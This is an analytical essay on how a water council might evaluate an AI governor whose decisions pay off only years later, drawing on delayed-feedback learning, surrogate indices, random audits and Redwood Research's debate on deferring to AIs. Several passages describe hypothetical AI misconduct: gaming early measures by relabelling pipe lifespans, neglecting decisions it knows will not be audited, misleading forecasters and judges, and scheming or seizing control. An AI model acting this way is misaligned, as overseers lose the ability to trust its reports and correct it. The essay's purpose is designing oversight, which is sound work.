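Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of how capable models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models led it in turn, with a median lead of about seven weeks. At that pace, about 30 models would lead the index during a four-year wait, and about 150 during the 20-year plan.

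Some of these changes at the top mean little. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score, however small, and the scores are uncertain. Claude Fable 5, for example, missed first place in June 2026 by 0.29 points, but the uncertainty range around its score was about 11 points wide. A council also doesn't need to switch models whenever the lead changes.

Still, few councils would want to keep one model for four years. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise 56 points in four years, more than twice the gap between o1-mini, the leader in September 2024, and GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in spring 2026.

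The original model will have been retired by the time the verdict arrives, so how much the council can learn from it about the current model depends on what the two models have in common. Suppose four good years have raised the council's confidence that its model is sound from 90% to 96%. Suppose also that each replacement has a 95% chance of inheriting whatever made the old model sound or unsound, and that if it doesn't, the council's confidence returns to 90%.

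If the council changes models once a year, it can be about 95% confident in the fourth successor. If it always switches to the latest leading model, it can be only 91% confident in the thirtieth, so four years of waiting have taught it almost nothing about the system it is using. It would learn more by judging something that changes more slowly, such as the developer's testing methods.

Online companies have a similar problem with long experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop about predicting long-term effects. Companies often keep improving a new feature while they test it, so the final result reflects a series of versions. The participants listed estimating the long-term effect of the last version as an unsolved problem. A ten-year record of "the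 water AI" would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

### How much late feedback slows learning

Even if the council kept the same system throughout, late verdicts would slow its learning. Computer scientists measure a learner's shortfall as *regret*, which is the total reward the best fixed strategy would have earned minus the total the learner earned. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) works out how regret grows when the result of each decision arrives late.

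Let f(n) be the ceiling on a method's regret over n decisions when it sees each result immediately. Let d be the number of further decisions it makes before a result arrives. If the world stays statistically the same, delay only adds to the ceiling:

f(n) + an amount roughly proportional to d

If conditions can change in any way at all, the ceiling becomes

(d + 1) × f(n / (d + 1))

For many methods, f(n) grows like √n, so the second formula becomes √((d + 1) × n). The table shows the rough size of both ceilings over 1,000 decisions, ignoring constant factors and taking the added amount to be d.

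| Decisions made before each result arrives | Conditions stay the same | Conditions can change in any way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 42 | 105 |
| 100 | 132 | 318 |

In a stable world, a late result is as useful as an early one once it arrives, so the delay hurts the learner mainly while it is acting without results. For a changing world, Joulani and colleagues propose running several copies of a learner, each of which makes a new decision only after it has seen the result of its last one. With a delay of ten decisions, this method needs eleven copies, and each learns from only one decision in eleven.

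Pipes corrode in much the same way from year to year, so a water council might be close to the stable case when it judges maintenance. It is closer to the changing case when it judges AI models, or drought plans in a warming climate, because by the time a verdict arrives, it may apply to conditions that no longer exist.

Both formulas assume that a decision affects only its own reward. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) drops this assumption and lets each action change the situation the learner faces next. When feedback is fairly generous, regret grows like √(K + D), where K is the number of learning episodes and D is the total delay across them. For 1,000 episodes, each with a delay of ten, this is again about 105.

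But their learner starts afresh in each episode, whereas a region has to live with the pipes it neglected. The results are therefore better evidence of how delay slows learning than of how much damage a council could suffer while it waits.

### When a wait is worth its cost

The council can weigh that damage against the benefits it gives up by waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 0.9 probability of being sound. Giving a sound AI more authority yields a benefit of 1 a year until the tenth year, when the authority stops being useful. Giving an unsound AI the same authority yields no benefit and eventually causes damage L. A four-year wait catches 60% of unsound systems, an eight-year wait catches 80%, and neither rejects any sound ones.

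If the council grants the authority now, it expects 0.9 × 10 in benefits and 0.1 × L in losses. If it waits four years, six years of benefits remain and the chance of promoting an unsound AI falls from 10% to 4%.

| When the council grants the authority | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Now | 9 − 0.1L |
| After four years | 5.4 − 0.04L |
| After eight years | 1.8 − 0.02L |
| Never | 0 |

Granting the authority now is best if L is below 60, and waiting four years is best if L is between 60 and 135. Above 135, the council should never grant it. Waiting eight years is never best, because it beats waiting four years only if L is above 180, where refusing altogether is better.

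If control of the sewers would save €10 million a year, a benefit of 1 stands for €10 million. A system that might cause one €300 million failure has an L of 30, so the council should promote it now. If it might cause €1 billion of damage, L is 100 and waiting four years is worthwhile. If it might cause €1.5 billion of damage, L is 150, and the system is too risky to promote even if it has passed the four-year test.

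The result changes a great deal if the authority stays useful for 30 years and everything else stays the same:

| Best choice | Useful for 10 years | Useful for 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grant now | L below 60 | L below 60 |
| Wait four years | 60 to 135 | 60 to 180 |
| Wait eight years | Never best | 180 to 990 |
| Never grant | Above 135 | Above 990 |

The limit for granting now doesn't move, because a four-year wait loses 3.6 in benefits however many good years follow. But an eight-year test becomes worthwhile for quite dangerous powers when 22 useful years remain after it. Long waits therefore suit authority that will last for decades. If the council expects to replace its model within three years, a four-year test of that model is pointless, and the council can only grant the authority now or refuse it.

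The share of unsound systems detected during the wait matters even more. If all the unsound systems behaved well until their authority vested, a four-year wait would be worth 5.4 − 0.1L. That is worse than granting the authority now, whatever L is, because the council would lose four years of benefits and run the same risk.

### The dispute over early handoff

The main argument for handing over early comes from people who worry about races between AI companies. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Redwood Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, considers when a company should let AIs do nearly all the work of making their successors safe, dealing with outside dangers and choosing a strategy. It thinks this would be safest with AIs only slightly more capable than the task requires, because more capable ones would be harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming against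 the company.

Redwood Research thinks fully deferring to such AIs is probably the best available strategy for a company that is very short of time. But it says that deferring in a rush is hugely risky, and that getting more time for safety work would be much better.

The timescales in this debate are far shorter than those of deferred evaluation. In one version of the argument, a company is three months ahead of a reckless rival and needs 25 to 125 years' worth of research to make the situation safe, so it would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as people could. If people had to check everything, the research might go only about ten times as fast, even with clever methods of oversight. Redwood Research suggests that AIs as capable as the best human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. At 30 times human speed, a four-year wait would be equivalent to 120 years of thinking.

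In the example, an outside danger of this kind raises the benefit of a sound AI. If each year of its help were worth 5 instead of 1, the council should grant authority now for any L below 300. But the potential loss is also larger if the AI could seize control of a company or a country, and it may increase much more than the benefit.

Critics point out that the rival might stumble, governments might step in, or the companies might agree to slow down. None of these can help if a hasty handoff goes wrong in the first month. Some critics go further and say that time pressure never justifies relying on AIs that nobody has good reason to trust. They fear that calling such a handoff reasonable will make it more likely. An absolute rule against such handoffs is hard to accept if every alternative is worse, but people in a race are likely to exaggerate how bad the alternatives are.

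A water council rarely faces a race like this. Its pipes won't fail because a neighbouring region appointed an AI first, so it can't cite the same urgency to justify skipping a test. Redwood Research's proposal also leaves humans to decide long-term questions about values, such as how people should govern the Earth, so it is a poor argument for giving an AI lasting political authority.

Some forecasters expect leaders to trust AIs too early and hand over decisions too late. If that happens, AIs might control their own data centres and design their successors while officials still insisted on approving every useful decision. Deferral could make this worse. A council might let an AI write all the control software in the first year, then spend ten years considering whether it should set the maintenance budget. The wait would delay the benefits of the AI's decisions without limiting the harm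 it could do.

### Vesting in parts

The council could also grant authority in instalments, as British banks can now pay part of a deferred bonus from the first year. Suppose it grants half now and half after four years. If half the authority brings half the benefit and half the risk, the plan is worth 7.2 − 0.07L. That is midway between the value of granting everything now and the value of granting everything after four years, so the plan is never better than the better of those two options.

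Part-vesting helps if the council can grant the safer half of the authority first. Suppose an unsound AI with that half does a quarter of the damage, and does the other three quarters only if it passes the four-year test. The plan is then worth 7.2 − 0.055L and is the best option when L is between 40 and 120. When L is 60, the plan is worth 3.9, while granting everything now and waiting four years are each worth 3.

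In the water example, the council might let the AI start scheduling repairs immediately but keep control of the total maintenance budget. A bad repair schedule is easy to correct, and the council would see the AI's work much sooner.

A system can game this arrangement by spending its early effort on improvements residents will notice, such as answering complaints quickly, and neglecting the buried pipes. The early instalments should therefore depend on things an early audit can check, such as whether the AI's inspection reports match what engineers find when they dig up the pipes.

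### Estimating late results from early ones

Doctors often judge a cancer drug by whether it shrinks tumours, because they can measure a tumour well before they know how long patients will live. Tumour shrinkage is a *surrogate*, an early measure that stands in for a later result. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one prediction of the later result.

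The method needs older data that include both the early measures and the late result. The researcher uses these data to find a formula that predicts the late result from the early measures, and applies it to a new experiment in which only the early measures are available. The difference between the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups is the estimated long-term effect. In the simplest case, the researcher multiplies the treatment's effect on each early measure by how strongly that measure predicts the late result, and adds up the products.

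Suppose old records from many water authorities show that every extra 10 km of overdue pipe in the third year predicts €4 million more damage by the tenth, and that every extra percentage point of leakage predicts €3 million more. A region with an AI governor has 50 km more overdue pipe than similar regions, but leakage is two percentage points lower. The index predicts €20 million more damage from the overdue pipe and €6 million less from the lower leakage, or €14 million more overall, seven years before the council could measure it.

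The estimate is reliable only if three things are true:

- *Unconfoundedness*: nothing apart from the AI explains the difference between the regions, once the researcher has allowed for what was known about them beforehand. Choosing the regions by lottery would ensure this.
- *Surrogacy*: the AI affects the late result only through the early measures. This fails if the AI also stops training engineers, since neither overdue pipe nor leakage would show it.
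- *Comparability*: the early measures predict the late result in the new regions just as they did in the old records.

If some of the AI's effect bypasses the early measures, the estimate can be wrong by any amount unless something limits the size of that effect. Athey and colleagues give a formula for the possible error. Without background variables, if the bypassing effect is never larger than c, the error is at most

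c × average of [ρ(S) × (1 − ρ(S))] / [ρ × (1 − ρ)]

Here ρ is the share of all regions that have an AI, and ρ(S) is the share among regions with early measures S. Suppose ρ is 50%, but ρ(S) is always either 90% or 10%. The fraction is then 0.09 / 0.25, or 0.36. If neglected training could change the damage by at most €40 million, the estimate could be wrong by at most about €14 million. The council would have to get the €40 million limit from another source, because it can't be calculated from the early data.

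Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. A randomised trial in Riverside put 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a comparison group, and researchers followed them for nine years. The programme raised average employment over those years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues tried to predict this figure from only Riverside's early results, using data on 13,725 people at three other sites to learn how early and late results were related.

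| Quarters of early results | Estimate if the early effect simply continued | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With a year and a half of data, the index came very close to the nine-year result. Assuming the early effect would last gave almost double the true figure, because the programme's benefits faded. But someone who used the index after only three months would have thought the programme nearly useless. Athey and colleagues know that a year and a half was enough because they also have the nine-year results. They therefore suggest building a library of indices that researchers have checked against long-term outcomes for programmes of the same kind.

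*Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) later tested its own version of the index on the GAIN data. The estimate was closer to the truth with 32 quarters of data than with 16, and adding earnings and welfare payments to employment also helped. Assuming that the average effect from the first eight years would continue still gave an estimate outside the plausible range for the long-term effect.

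The index did much worse on Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) reports that the standard method substantially underestimated the programme's effects on earnings and employment in the fourth year. Trainees had less time to work, so their early earnings fell. In the data used to fit the index, low early earnings were probably partly a sign of lower ability, which also lowers later earnings. The index therefore treated the trainees' low early earnings as a sign that they would earn less later.

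Riverside's programme, by contrast, encouraged people to take any job they could find, so its benefits appeared immediately. A water AI that replaces old pipes is more like Job Corps. The AI spends money and closes roads in the first years, so an index built on old accounts could wrongly rate it as badly managed.

### Gaming the early measures

Companies that run online services have much more experience with early measures than governments do, and most of it is encouraging. Sigerson and colleagues cite a review of 200 Netflix experiments, in which deciding whether to launch a feature after two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as waiting two months 95% of the time. Workshop participants agreed that something that looks good early rarely turns out to be harmful.

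The exceptions include changes to the quality of what users see. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking system, including rules against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more items. After two years, they were less active than other users. Cutting pipe maintenance is also a hidden reduction in quality, so the Netflix figure is little reassurance for a water council. Its "long term" is also only two months, which is very short for a public authority.

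Early measures are also subject to Goodhart's law. One workshop participant described a company where people who use the service on the seventh day are usually still using it on the sixtieth. A team could raise the seventh-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but this wouldn't make anyone like the service more.

The water AI could do the same with overdue pipe. If it extended the official life of its pipes from 60 years to 80, the extra 50 km of overdue pipe might disappear from the records without any of it being replaced. The index would then predict €6 million less damage than in similar regions, instead of €14 million more. The council can't learn about this risk from the old records, because earlier managers had no reason to manipulate an index that didn't exist.

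The statistics may make the problem worse by looking precise. Sigerson and colleagues note that surrogate indices often have much narrower margins of error than direct measurements of the late result. Those margins cover ordinary statistical uncertainty but not the possibility that the assumptions are false. The council could reduce the danger by having outsiders collect the measures and by adding new ones the AI doesn't know about. It would also have to keep checking the index against real ten-year results.

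### Forecasts and random full audits

In the second year, the council could instead ask forecasters how likely the tenth-year panel is to approve each of the AI's decisions, and act on their forecasts immediately. Years later, it would give a random sample of the decisions the full review and pay the forecasters according to their accuracy.

Random selection can keep the forecasts honest without a review of everything. Suppose a forecaster believes that the panel will approve a decision with probability p, but reports q. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is

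p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

The expected penalty is smallest when q equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting honestly. If the council reviews only one decision in ten, the expected penalty is a tenth as large, but the best forecast is the same. The council can multiply the payments by ten to restore the original incentive.

If the AI made 500 major decisions and each full review cost €200,000, reviewing all of them would cost €100 million. Reviewing 50 would cost €10 million and still give a rough check on the forecasts. If the forecasters correctly gave every decision a 90% chance of approval, between about 82% and 98% of the 50 would usually be approved. A sample of that size is therefore enough to detect badly inflated forecasts but not slightly optimistic ones.

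Sigerson and colleagues indirectly support this arrangement. The workshop participants agreed that nobody can validate an early measure without running at least some experiments for the full period, and that a company can learn a great deal from even a few. They also warned that companies don't choose their long experiments at random. Teams usually stop a test early if its effect is very large, so they have less evidence about how well early measures identify bad changes.

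A council would have the same problem. If it cancelled every decision that forecasters expected to turn out badly, it would never find out whether they were right. To test the forecasters as well as the AI, it would have to go ahead with a few of the low-risk ones, such as a cheaper method of repairing minor pipes.

The council should hold the lottery just before the reviews begin. If the AI knew in its second year which decisions would get a full review, it could take care over those and neglect the rest.

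Even honest forecasters predict the panel's verdict, which may not match the condition of the pipes. If they think the judges will care mostly about low bills, they will give high marks to an AI that keeps bills low. An AI that briefs both the forecasters and the judges could mislead both in the same way, and the forecasts would then look accurate. The full reviews need physical evidence, such as a sample of pipes that engineers have dug up and measured, as well as a panel's opinion.

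Forecasters would also have to wait ten years for their first results. Until then, the council would have to trust them based on their record on other questions, or test them on past decisions.

### Replaying old decisions

The council could also test the AI on past decisions. For example, it could give the AI the files a water authority had in 1995, ask it to set the maintenance budget, and compare its answer with what happened over the next ten years. The council could run hundreds of these tests in an afternoon because the consequences are already known.

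But the records show only the results of the choices people made. Suppose the council has 1,000 old decisions about whether to replace a section of pipe. The managers replaced 800 and postponed 200. The AI would postpone 300. If its choices were unrelated to theirs, it would agree with them on only 60 of those postponements. In the other 240 cases, the managers replaced the pipe, so nobody knows whether the old pipe would have burst.

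The 60 matching cases may also be misleading. Good managers postponed work on pipes they had reason to think were sound, perhaps because an engineer had looked at them and never wrote it down. If those pipes lasted, it doesn't follow that the AI's other 240 would have. The council could use an engineering model to estimate what would have happened to the 240, but it would then be testing the AI partly against the model's assumptions.

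Online companies can replay decisions more reliably than water authorities can, because they have thousands of randomised experiments. Sigerson and colleagues describe how Netflix uses its past experiments to test which rule for choosing features to launch would have most improved the long-term result. Water authorities have seldom chosen at random which pipes to replace. If a council now chose at random among the pipes its engineers were undecided about, later councils would have much better cases to replay.

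The AI may also have been trained on the outcomes. A model trained on accounts of a famous drought can appear far-sighted by recommending a reservoir the year before it. Removing names and dates from the files might not prevent this, since a distinctive series of rainfall figures could identify the place.

Paper maintenance records that nobody has put online would be the best material, because a model is very unlikely to have seen them. The council could alter some of the cases, for instance by changing the age of the pipes, to see whether the AI responds to the evidence or only recognises the case. The council should use each file sparingly and keep the answers from the developer, who could otherwise train the next model to pass the test without making it better at looking after pipes.
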